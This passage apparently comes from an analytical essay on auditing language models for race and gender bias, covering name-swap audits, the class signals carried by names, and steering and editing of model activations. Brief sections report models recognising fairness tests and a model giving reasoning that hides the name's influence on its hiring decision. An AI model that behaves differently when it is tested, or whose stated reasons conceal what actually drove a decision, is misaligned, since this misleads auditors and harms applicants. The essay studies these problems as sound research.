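GPT-oss-120b may be a similar case among the models. Its race gap was only −0.16 points, yet its decision changed in 2,803 pairs (12%), with almost equal numbers in each direction (1,382 and 1,421). GPT-3.5-turbo had a much larger gap but changed its decision in only half as many pairs. GPT-oss-120b may favour different groups for different jobs, react to individual names in ways unrelated to race, or answer inconsistently. Repeating each prompt would show how many of its changes are noise, and a breakdown by job and by name would help explain the rest.

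Such breakdowns need large samples. If an auditor divided Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs equally among 20 occupations, each occupation would have about 1,200 pairs, enough to detect a gap of 2 points if 6% of pairs are discordant. At GPT-oss-120b's rate of 12%, the gap would have to be nearly 3 points to be detected reliably. With 20 tests, at least one is likely to look significant by chance, so the auditor should choose the groups of jobs before looking at the results.

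## What does swapping a name actually change?

Suppose a model consistently rejects a résumé from Lakisha Brown and accepts the same résumé from Emily Brown. Only the name changed, so the model must be responding to it. But a name can signal more than race. To an American reader, "Lakisha" may also suggest a poorer family or a particular generation, and to a model it may just be a rarer string of letters. Critics of paired audits ask how much of the difference in the model's decisions is due to race, and some doubt that the question has an answer.

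### Names and social class

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with first names from New York birth records. About 92% of both the children named DaQuan and those named Jabari have Black mothers, but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. Respondents identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names were typical of the least-educated mothers, and 59.5% of the time when they were typical of the most-educated.

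The names that signal race most reliably also tend to suggest less education, and names that avoid suggesting less education often fail to signal race. A weak signal makes discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose an employer calls back applicants it believes to be Black 10 percentage points less often than everyone else. An auditor would measure a gap of about 9 points using names that employers recognise as Black 91.8% of the time, but about 6 points using names they recognise 59.5% of the time.

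Surnames also affect whether people recognise a name as Black. Respondents recognised 82.5% of Black first names when a typically Black surname followed, and 66.5% when a typically white one did. Gaddis describes three audits of American employers from around the same time that addressed similar questions but reached different conclusions about race. The one that found no discrimination had paired generic or white first names with Black surnames, so employers may not have realised that those applicants were meant to be Black.

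For *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked 11,530 respondents about class directly, across five surveys. Respondents tended to assume that someone with a Black or Hispanic name had less education, a lower income and a lower social class than someone with a white name. In one survey, the researchers told respondents which degree the person held. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same degree. The difference was considerably smaller, but still present, when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

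So listing the same degree under both names doesn't remove the class signal. But these respondents were asked to think about class in a survey, and an employer skimming résumés might not think about it. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the employers in their audit inferred class from the names.

First names also go in and out of fashion, so a candidate named Deborah is probably older than one named Harper. Age is easier to control because an auditor can state the same age for both candidates, as Gao and colleagues did.

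Crabtree and colleagues describe two views on whether an auditor should try to remove the class signal from names. A researcher who wants to isolate race will look for Black and white names that suggest the same class. But employers may discriminate partly by assuming that Black applicants are poor, in which case matching the names on class would remove part of what the audit is supposed to detect.

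### Checking the names

Auditors usually address these problems by using several names per group, surveying how people perceive them, and comparing names within a group as well as between groups. *Bias in the Tails* uses 40 first names for each combination of race and gender, so one odd name can't determine the result. It gives men and women of the same race the same surname so that only the first name signals gender.

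Vohra and Ravikiran also ran a placebo test. They took names from a single race and gender, sorted them into made-up groups, and put them through the same ranking task as the real groups. Race and gender can't cause a gap between these groups, so any gap shows how large a difference the design produces by chance. They also recalculated their main results leaving out one of their 40 names at a time, and no result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

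A placebo test can't separate race from class, though. If every Black-coded name on the list sounds poorer than every white-coded name, class can account for part of the difference between the groups even when the differences within each group are tiny. An auditor could compare DaQuan with Jabari, but if the model treated Jabari better, that might be because the name suggests a more educated family or because the model didn't recognise it as Black.

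Perception surveys are also limited because they show what a name suggests to someone who is asked about it, and a decision may not depend on that. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes this point about models, which may associate a surname with high status without favouring it in a later decision.

### AgentFairBench

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these extra signals for the names it uses. The benchmark asks models to screen job applicants, approve loans and prioritise patients, using invented profiles that don't mention age, gender or location. Each profile goes to the model in six separate calls, once with a name from each of six groups (Black-coded, Hispanic-coded and white-coded names for men and for women). Each group has five names, for a total of 30.

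Ten volunteers rated the names without seeing any profile. They identified the intended race every time. They also read Black-coded names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and never did so for white-coded names. The other ratings were:

| | White-coded | Black-coded | Hispanic-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read as foreign-born | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Familiarity (5 is most common) | 3.95 | 3.01 | 3.95 |
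| Ease of pronunciation (higher is easier) | 4.60 | 4.89 | 4.74 |

If a model marks down Hispanic-coded names, it may be reacting to assumed immigration status. Morla and colleagues therefore don't interpret any of their results for these names as effects of race. They treat the other results as responses to everything a name suggests, including class and familiarity.

They tested 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions. In four, all in hiring, some groups scored higher than others too consistently for chance to be a likely explanation. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. Prejudice against lower-class names can't explain this, since the volunteers never read white-coded names as lower in status.

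Pronunciation might explain why white men came last. Morla and colleagues had expected white-coded names to be the easiest to say, but the volunteers rated white men's names second-hardest of the six groups. The researchers then removed the two names with the surname Schroeder, one of which was the hardest of all, and recalculated. White men still came last in three of the four cases, and the gap grew in two, which is weak evidence against that explanation. With only five names per group, the researchers also can't rule out that a few individual names caused the whole effect.

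An earlier draft of their work had reported a much larger disparity because of a statistical mistake that other auditors could easily make. The draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups with the gap between two runs on the same input. If the scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 10, two runs will differ by 11.3 points on average, but the highest and lowest of six will differ by 25.3, because six draws are more likely than two to include extreme scores. The ratio is therefore 2.25 even with no discrimination. The draft had found a ratio of about 2.4 and treated it as evidence of bias.

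### Equal averages, unequal spread

Heckman and Siegelman (1993), in *The Urban Institute Audit Studies*, argued that an audit can mislead even if names signal nothing but race. A résumé leaves out much of what makes someone good at a job. If this unobserved quality varies more in one group than in the other, an audit can find discrimination where there is none or miss it where it exists.

Suppose two groups of applicants have identical résumés and the same average true quality, 50, but the standard deviation is 10 in group A and 15 in group B. The employer can see each person's true quality, as it partly could in an interview with a human tester, and hires everyone above 70. A member of group A then has to be two standard deviations above average to be hired, while a member of group B has to be only 1.33 above.

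| | Group A hired | Group B hired |
|---|---|---|
| Bar at 70 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| Bar at 30 | 97.7% | 90.9% |
| Bar at 70, and the employer deducts 5 points from group B | 2.3% | 4.8% |

In the first two rows, the employer applies the same bar to everyone, yet in an audit it would appear to favour B when the bar is high and A when the bar is low. In the third row, the employer penalises group B but would still appear to favour that group.

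From a written résumé, the employer can only guess at the unobserved quality. But believing that this quality varies more in one group can have the same effect. A selective employer will favor that group, and an employer that accepts almost everyone will avoid it.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, proposed a correction that requires résumés of varying quality. If unobserved quality follows a normal curve, the chance of being hired is Φ((q − bar)/σ), where q is the group's average quality, bar is the hiring threshold, σ is the group's standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Suppose better résumés raise average quality by 5 points in both groups, and (q − bar)/σ rises from −2 to −1.5 for group A, a gain of 0.5, and from −1.33 to −1 for group B, a gain of 0.33. A's gain is 1.5 times B's, so B's standard deviation is 1.5 times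 A's.

The auditor can now put both groups on one scale by multiplying B's values by 1.5. In the first row of the table, B's −1.33 becomes −2, the same as A's, so there is no penalty. In the third row, B's −1.67 becomes −2.5. That is 0.5 below A's value, the same drop as losing 5 points of résumé quality, so the correction recovers the hidden penalty. Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and still found discrimination against Black applicants.

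Neumark's correction assumes that employers value the same improvement equally in both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, a stronger résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names much more than those with Black-sounding names. Employers might have expected more variation among Black applicants, or they might have paid less attention to Black applicants' qualifications. The correction would treat this lower attention as if it were an expectation of more variation.

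This objection is less serious for a language model, because both versions of the application contain the same text apart from the name, and there is no interview. If the model treats Lakisha differently because one group appeared to vary more in its training data, it is still relying on her name. But the direction of the gap may depend on how selective the model is. GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured white-coded names in Gao and colleagues' audit, accepted 91% of candidates. It might not favour the same group if an employer told it to pick the best 5%. An auditor can check by varying the quality of the résumés and the strictness of the instructions.

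### Can an audit change someone's race?

Some statisticians hold that something can be a cause only if someone could, at least in principle, change it. Nobody can change an applicant's race while keeping her otherwise the same, so on this view it makes no sense to ask what effect her race had.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that an audit needs to change only the race a decision-maker perceives, not anyone's actual race. The change takes place when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race. The auditor can hold constant anything that happened before that moment, such as the applicant's schooling. The effect includes anything the decision-maker then infers from the applicant's race, such as how reliable she is.

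This fits a name swap well, since an auditor can change the name a model receives. It also explains why an auditor shouldn't try to hold constant every belief that follows from perceived race. But it doesn't fully separate race from class, because a name like DaQuan can suggest both. It also leaves out earlier discrimination. If a school treated Lakisha unfairly and her grades suffered, both versions of her résumé will contain those lower grades.

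### Is there a "race itself" to isolate?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category, made up partly of the meanings and social relations that go with it. She therefore objects to treating race as a separate detail of a person that one could switch while everything else stayed the same. She accepts that auditors can change the outward signs of race, but if she is right, an audit that changes only a name has reduced race to those signs.

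Suppose Lakisha's résumé says she led her university's Black Students' Association. If an auditor changes her name to Emily to make her seem white and leaves that line alone, readers will interpret the line differently, because it would be unusual for a white student to lead the association. If the auditor changes the line too, the two résumés no longer list the same experience. The auditor therefore has to decide what counts as part of race before comparing the résumés, and the comparison can't show whether that decision was right.

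Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a similar argument about sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* Computer scientists often define fairness with causal diagrams. A diagram of admissions, for example, might have an arrow from an applicant's sex to her choice of subject and another from subject to admission. Using such a diagram means assuming that someone could change how sex affects choice of subject without changing sex itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means, socially, to be a woman or a man, so removing them all would leave no "sex itself" to cause anything. They conclude that you can't identify discrimination just by checking whether a decision would have been different if the person's sex had been different. You also need an account of what the category is and why it is wrong to treat people differently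 because of it.

Defenders of audits can accept much of this. Sen and Wasow (2016), whom Crabtree and colleagues cite, describe race as a "bundle of sticks". An experimenter can't change the whole bundle but can change one part of it, such as a name, and measure the effect. Even if the philosophical objection is right, an audit can still show that a model rejects Lakisha's résumé and accepts Emily's. An employer has no good reason to want different answers for those two résumés, whether the model is reacting to race, class or both.

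I think that reply succeeds for the narrow claim about names.

A name-swap audit doesn't support a statement such as "race lowers applicants' scores by 2 points after accounting for class", because it can't separate the effect of race from that of class. A model that ignores names might also mark people down for leading the Black Students' Association, which auditors can detect only if they change such details too.

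### Wording, order and rare names

One problem specific to models is that small changes to the prompt can alter the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes the bias that an earlier audit found in hiring e-mails as "prompt-sensitive and idiosyncratic". But rewording the instructions made almost no difference in the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran.

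Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether the result changes when models rank people side by side instead of rating them one at a time. In an audit of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) had found that models favoured minority claimants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage. When they reran Lukk's materials, the effects were in the same directions as in the original audit but were too uncertain to confirm its findings.

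The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as their names. In rankings of four, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That is about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first would therefore find a gap caused by the order rather than by race, so audits need to rotate the order.

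A model might also respond less predictably to rare names, whatever race they suggest. A common name like Emily may be a single token, while a rarer one is split into an unusual sequence of tokens. Since Black-coded names in audits tend to be less familiar, this effect could look like a response to race. An auditor could test for it by adding rare white-coded names and common Black-coded ones. Individual names made so little difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's data that the problem is probably small for those five models.

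### Labels instead of names

An auditor can avoid the ambiguity of names by stating the applicant's race, but this may not measure the same thing as a name does. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tested names, labels, dialect and earlier conversations in 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. For each question, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the model's answer compared with giving no cue.

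The changes in the answers had an average correlation of 0.98 when the same type of cue signalled a Black user and a white user, but only 0.66 when different types of cue signalled the same race. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Names produced little or no average gap between Black and white users, while labels and dialect often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues suggested that the model favoured Black users and others suggested that it favoured white users.

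Each type of cue also has its own side effects. Dialect changes the wording of the question, for example from "I have had" to "I done had". A label such as "Black male" makes race explicit, which may trigger behavior the model learned in training against bias. An audit that uses one type of cue can't show how the model would respond to another.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) used labels to study job postings. They wrote 20 pairs of postings with the same job title. One posting in each pair welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Six small open models played either a recruiter recommending the job to a candidate or a job seeker rating interest in it, on a scale from 1 to 10.

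In the recruiter role, the "cultural fit" version lowered the average score by 2.20 points for Black candidates and 1.00 for white ones. For the job-seeker role, the researchers repeated the test with race "not specified":

| Job seeker's stated race | Welcoming posting | "Cultural fit" posting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 8.18 | 7.45 | −0.73 |
| White | 8.11 | 7.42 | −0.68 |
| Asian American | 8.43 | 7.35 | −1.08 |
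| Hispanic American | 8.52 | 7.27 | −1.25 |
| Black or African American | 8.48 | 6.88 | −1.60 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi correctly conclude that the label drives the differences between groups, but the design guarantees this result. The profile contained no other sign of race, so without the label there were no groups to compare. The more informative result is that the models treated a white job seeker almost exactly like one of unspecified race. For Black job seekers, the label added 0.87 points to the drop. About a third of that came from greater interest in the welcoming posting, and the rest from less interest in the other one.

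The researchers didn't repeat the test without labels in the recruiter role, which is closer to a real hiring process. Even in that role, the model was judging how well a job suited a candidate, so a low score might have been a prediction that a Black candidate would feel unwelcome. The profiles were also nearly empty. The recruiter prompt stated the candidate's race, that they were looking for a job, and that no other background was available. The researchers acknowledge that a model may give the label more weight in such a profile than in a full résumé. Realistic details about the employer can also change the result.

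### Models that recognise a test

A model might also recognise an artificial prompt as a test and answer more carefully than it would in real use. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, models usually described side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as fairness tests. When the researchers showed models a request with a single application and asked an open question about its purpose, none of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. Only 2% did for rankings in which the applicants differed in quality as well as race.

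The rates were much higher when Vohra and Ravikiran gave models a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test. For single applications, the rates ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But models also chose the fairness test for 74% of the placebo rankings, which had no demographic contrast to detect, so having the list probably led models to that answer.

Neither question shows whether recognising a test changes a model's decisions. The ties in the side-by-side comparisons don't show this either, because equal ranks are also the sensible answer for identical applications. To find out, an auditor would have to present the same applicants in an obvious test and in a disguised one, using a format where a tie isn't the natural answer.

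## What happens when both tests are run on the same model?

An audit and an internal test can give conflicting results on the same model. For example, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, approved Black-named and white-named mortgage applicants at almost the same rate. But when they pushed the model's activations along a race direction, nearly all the approvals they tested became denials. They concluded that fair outputs can mask biased internals. Whether the results support that conclusion depends largely on how far they pushed the activations.

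### A clean audit of mortgage decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann, of the Bank of England, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). They differed only in the applicant's name, which came from either a list of 15 typically Black names or a list of 15 typically white names. The researchers restricted the model's answer to two tokens, A for approve and B for deny.

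The model approved 27.27% of the white-named applicants and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white name and 10 the Black name. McNemar's test gives p = 0.83, so chance could easily produce this split. The researchers also found no significant racial gap in the logit difference between approval and denial. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the model wasn't answering at random.

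We can work out how large a gap this audit could have missed. With *b* = 12, *c* = 10 and *n* = 1,500, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ √22 / 1,500 ≈ 0.31 percentage points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 points. That rules out a gap as large as the 2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring decisions. But if a lender processed 100,000 applications from each group, a 0.7-point gap would still mean 700 more approvals for the white-named group.

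### What the researchers found inside

For each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the white-named applicant's activations from the Black-named applicant's and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference, μ, grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the final layer. They interpret the growth as the model amplifying a racial signal, and the fall as a fail-safe that suppresses the signal before it reaches the answer.

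Their other figures suggest a simpler explanation. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layers 24 and 46, so it grew between those layers mostly because all the activations grew. In the final layer, the paired activations became slightly less similar in direction, but suppressing the signal should have made them more similar. Models of this kind rescale their activations just before the output, which alone could shrink the difference.

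Next, the researchers steered the model on 100 of the pairs. For the 32 white-named applicants it had approved, they added multiples of μ to the model's activations. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times μ turned almost all of these approvals into denials. The same multiple had little effect in early or late layers.

### How large is 40 times the difference?

The researchers calculated μ as the average distance the activations move along this direction when a white name is replaced with a Black one. They tested pushes of 5 to 40 times μ, so even the smallest was five times as large as the average effect of changing the name. The audit tested the name change itself, which averages one μ, and hardly any decisions changed.

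A push can reverse a decision that a change of name leaves alone, as with Lakisha Brown's résumé. If each μ lowers the logit difference by 0.11 and a change of name has the effect of one μ, an applicant who starts at 4 is still approved after a change of name (3.89) but denied after a push of 40 μ (−0.4). This assumes the effect is linear. In a real network, a small push might have no effect below some threshold. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often move activations outside the range a model normally produces, which makes it doubtful that the results describe its normal behaviour.

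A large push might also change decisions whatever its direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) added random vectors to an older model, GPT-2-XL. A vector as long as an ordinary steering vector made no obvious difference to the text, but one ten times as long did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports results more favourable to Tripathy and Buckmann. Random pushes shorter than the activations left at least 29 of 30 refusals in place, and only a much longer push along one random direction overturned about half of them. Since μ was about 1% of the size of Gemma's activations, a push of 40 μ is about 40% of their size, which is in the shorter range. But these studies used different models and tasks, so settling the question requires pushing Gemma the same distance in random directions.

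Tripathy and Buckmann's placebo test was meant to fill this gap. They calculated average differences from pairs in which both names were white or both were Black, and steered with those instead. Far fewer decisions changed. However, the placebo vectors were much shorter than the race vector, and they report no rescaling. If the race vector has length 10 and the placebo has length 2, multiplying both by 40 gives pushes of 400 and 80. A fair comparison would multiply the placebo by 200. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) scales its vectors to a common length for this reason. The placebo result is good evidence that the model encodes race, because it shows that Black and white names differ more consistently than names within one group do, but it doesn't show that the race direction influences the decision more than another direction of the same length would.

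A test the researchers call cross-layer steering has the same problem. They took μ from layers 40 to 46, added it at layer 24, and found that the vector from layer 46 flipped every approval at a multiple of only 10. They take this as proof that the late layers still carry information relevant to the decision. But μ is longest in layer 46 and only begins to grow around layer 24, so they added a vector much larger than 10 times layer 24's own μ. A direction taken from one layer also may not represent the same thing in another.

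### The asymmetry between groups

The reverse push provides better evidence. Moving Black-named applicants towards the white average by the same multiple of μ changed far fewer decisions. The two pushes have the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference. But this doesn't show that the race direction is special, because a push along almost any direction will favour approval one way and denial the other.

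Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the hidden bias is asymmetric, because a push towards the Black average turned approvals into denials, while a push towards the white average rarely turned denials into approvals. Part of this asymmetry could come from how far the applicants started from the decision threshold. The model denied 73% of applications, including some with credit scores close to 300. Suppose a typical approval has a logit difference of 3, a typical denial has one of −8, and the push moves each by 4 towards the opposite decision. The approval flips and the denial doesn't, even though the model responded equally to both pushes. Measuring the change in the logit difference instead of counting flips would separate these explanations.

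The pattern also varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B passed the same audit, but steering had its greatest effect on decisions about Black-named applicants, and in later layers. Llama-3.1-8B also passed, but steering produced no reliable flips in its decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half, a sign that steering had damaged the model. Because the test forces a choice between A and B, it records a decision even when the model would otherwise have produced nonsense.

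The researchers then looked for race using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept. The researchers used ready-made autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, for four of Gemma's layers. They searched for features that differed between Black-named and white-named applications after accounting for income, credit score and the other variables. The features that differed most had no recognisable connection with race.

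They suggest that the model spreads racial information over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to isolate it. It is also possible that μ, measured at the last token of the prompt, isn't mainly about race.

### Latent capacity and actual reliance

A model has a *latent capacity* for bias if some intervention, instruction or further training would make its decisions depend on race. It relies on race in a particular use only if changing the signal of race changes its decisions there. Tripathy and Buckmann found evidence of this capacity in Gemma, but almost no reliance on race in the mortgage decisions they audited.

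They argue that the capacity matters anyway, because changed instructions or a small amount of further training can turn it into biased decisions. This is a good reason to audit a model with the lender's actual instructions, and again after every update. It is weaker evidence that the original model had a hidden bias, since any model that distinguishes two sets of names can be trained to treat them differently.

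Joshi and colleagues call a direction that reliably shifts behaviour a "control handle", though the model may not use it in its own computation. Fuentes and Mueller provide an example. When they steered three small models along an expertise direction in the hiring task, a negative push cut Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Without steering, though, the model's decisions didn't follow this direction, and rejected candidates often scored higher on it than accepted ones.

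None of the three models showed a significant gap in hiring rates by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller argue that such behavioural tests underestimate bias, partly because a user's stated race or gender affected the expertise score in a separate question-answering task. This would matter in hiring only if a name moved a résumé far enough along the direction to change a decision, and there was no evidence of that in the hiring rates.

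### A push of natural size can mislead too

Tripathy and Buckmann could have tested a change of natural size by copying the model's activations for the Black-named applicant into its run for the matching white-named one. Nguyen and Tan did something similar with their race subspace, and the result usually matched the effect of changing the name. But copying only part of the activations can also create an effect that the model never produces on its own.

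*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is −1 for white names and 1 for Black names, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for everyone, but raising it would lower the approval logit. Changing the name therefore doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose a tester searches for a direction that affects approvals and finds one halfway between the two activations, (0.71, 0.71). The white-named applicant is at (−1, 0) and the Black-named one at (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), and its component along the tester's direction is (1, 1). Copying the Black-named applicant's value along this direction to the white-named applicant therefore moves the latter to (0, 1). This switches on the second activation, a dormant pathway that no name would have activated, and the approval logit falls.

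The edit here is shorter than the natural difference, so keeping edits small doesn't prevent the illusion. A good check is to copy the whole set of activations as well. In the example, this gives (1, 0) and leaves the logit unchanged, which exposes the error. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that searching for directions with large effects can yield an effect even larger than that of copying everything. Tripathy and Buckmann's method avoids this particular problem because μ contains only differences that the names produce.

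### Hiring: gaps that appear with realistic detail

In hiring, the two tests have supported each other. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps in a paired audit and then reduced them by editing the models' activations. They gave models 111 real IT résumés, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

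The four open models the researchers tested showed gaps of about 2 points or less when the prompt contained little other information. The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and text from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps reached 12 points, and wherever they appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

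The gaps were hard to predict. In the three commercial models, they disappeared when the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, and returned when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size.

Realistic detail also made some models stricter, which can widen a gap by itself. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple version and 40% in the realistic one. If candidates' logit differences follow a normal curve of the same width in both versions, the lower acceptance rate alone would make the gap about 1.8 times as large, raising it from 2 points to less than 4. The gap rose to 11 points, which suggests that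 the new details also made the model respond more strongly to the names.

### Closing the gap from inside

Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of invented decision scenarios. They then applied affine editing, which moves the model's activations along each direction to the midpoint between two groups, at every layer and token of the open models. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1.

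This is stronger evidence of reliance than Tripathy and Buckmann's steering, because the models already treated the candidates differently and the edit removed most of that difference without pushing any candidate's result far beyond the two groups' averages. The directions also worked on prompts very different from the ones used to find them, whereas Nguyen and Tan's subspace often failed when the prompt format changed.

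In another test, the researchers removed the names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white and similar in standing and location, to signal a white one. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse graduates, and the same edit greatly reduced the gap. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or region. But the direction came from names, so some of the effect must have depended on something that the names and colleges both signal. Race is the obvious possibility, though names also signal social class.

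The edit had side effects. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates it accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
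| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Even with a gap of 12 points, raising the less favoured half of the candidates to match the other half would increase the overall acceptance rate by only 6 points, and it rose by 13.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient for some other reason. Running the same edit along random directions would show how much of the change is related to race or gender.

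An auditor also has to repeat the paired audit after an edit, as Karvonen and Marks did, because reducing an internal difference doesn't guarantee fairer outputs. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend books, films or games to users who differed only in a stated gender, age or race. For each pair of prompts, they measured how much the activations differed and how much the lists of recommendations differed. The correlation between the two rarely exceeded 0.22. Steering the models reduced the difference in activations by as much as a factor of eight, but the lists became more different in every condition they tested. Their internal measure counts any difference in the activations, including differences that later layers don't use, so a weak correlation isn't surprising.

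### Reasoning that leaves out race and gender

Many models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this reasoning gave the real grounds for a decision, an auditor could detect reliance on race or gender by reading it. Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning in cases where the models had shown significant gaps, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. Neither method found any mention of race or gender.

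In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, and in none of these cases did the model acknowledge a demographic factor in its reasoning. For example, it accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. In both answers, the model noted about twenty years of IT experience, a background in government and the military, and an unpolished format. It treated Williams's skills as transferable but questioned whether Baker would be among the top candidates.

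Each explanation would look reasonable on its own, so the contradiction is visible only when the two are compared. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful because it omits something that affected the answer. Some of the 63 changes may have been random rather than caused by race or gender, but random changes wouldn't consistently favour the same groups.

Models sometimes mention race or gender in their reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on a larger set of résumés from Karvonen and Marks. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the reasoning cited the attribute as a justification in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. They found unmentioned preferences of about 3 to 5 points for women and for Black candidates. In many other combinations of model and test, the reasoning cited race or gender too often for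 a bias to count as unmentioned. Their count of citations includes statements that race was *not* a factor, so a citation doesn't necessarily present race as a reason for the decision. An auditor therefore can't determine whether a model is biased by checking whether its reasoning mentions race.

### Twenty-nine models and one internal measure

Wang and colleagues found that models' behaviour and internals seemed to agree. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, each model made 400 choices between two candidates. The candidates differed in their qualifications, and each profile stated the person's race and gender and whether they reported a disability. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each of these details changed a candidate's odds of being chosen.

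Nine of the models were base models, trained only to predict text. The other twenty were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions and human norms. The instruction-tuned models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues also compared ten instruction-tuned models with their own base versions, which isolates the effect of the further training. The first two columns below show the effects on the log-odds of being chosen. The last two, calculated from the published estimates, show each effect as a share of the effect of one standard deviation in grades.

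| Candidate | Base | Tuned | Share of grade effect, base | Share of grade effect, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 18% | 25% |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 13% | 19% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 24% | 18% |

Wang and colleagues report that tuning increased the female advantage by 396%, the Black advantage by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. These figures are correct, but the base models barely responded to anything, including qualifications. Tuning also made them much more sensitive to grades, skills and experience. Relative to the effect of grades, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only moderately, and the disability penalty shrank.

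To look inside the models, the researchers began with two candidates described as white men without disabilities. They changed one label on the first candidate, for example to disabled, and recorded the activations at the last token before and after. In the final step, a language model scores each possible next token by comparing its activations with a stored vector for that token. The model had to answer "1" or "2" to choose a candidate, so the researchers measured, at each layer *l*,

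(h⁽ˡ⁾(changed label) − h⁽ˡ⁾(original label)) · (u₁ − u₂)

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the activations at layer *l*, and u₁ and u₂ are the stored vectors for "1" and "2". A positive value means the new label moved the activations towards choosing the first candidate. They averaged this value over 1,770 pairs of candidates and subtracted the base model's result from the tuned model's.

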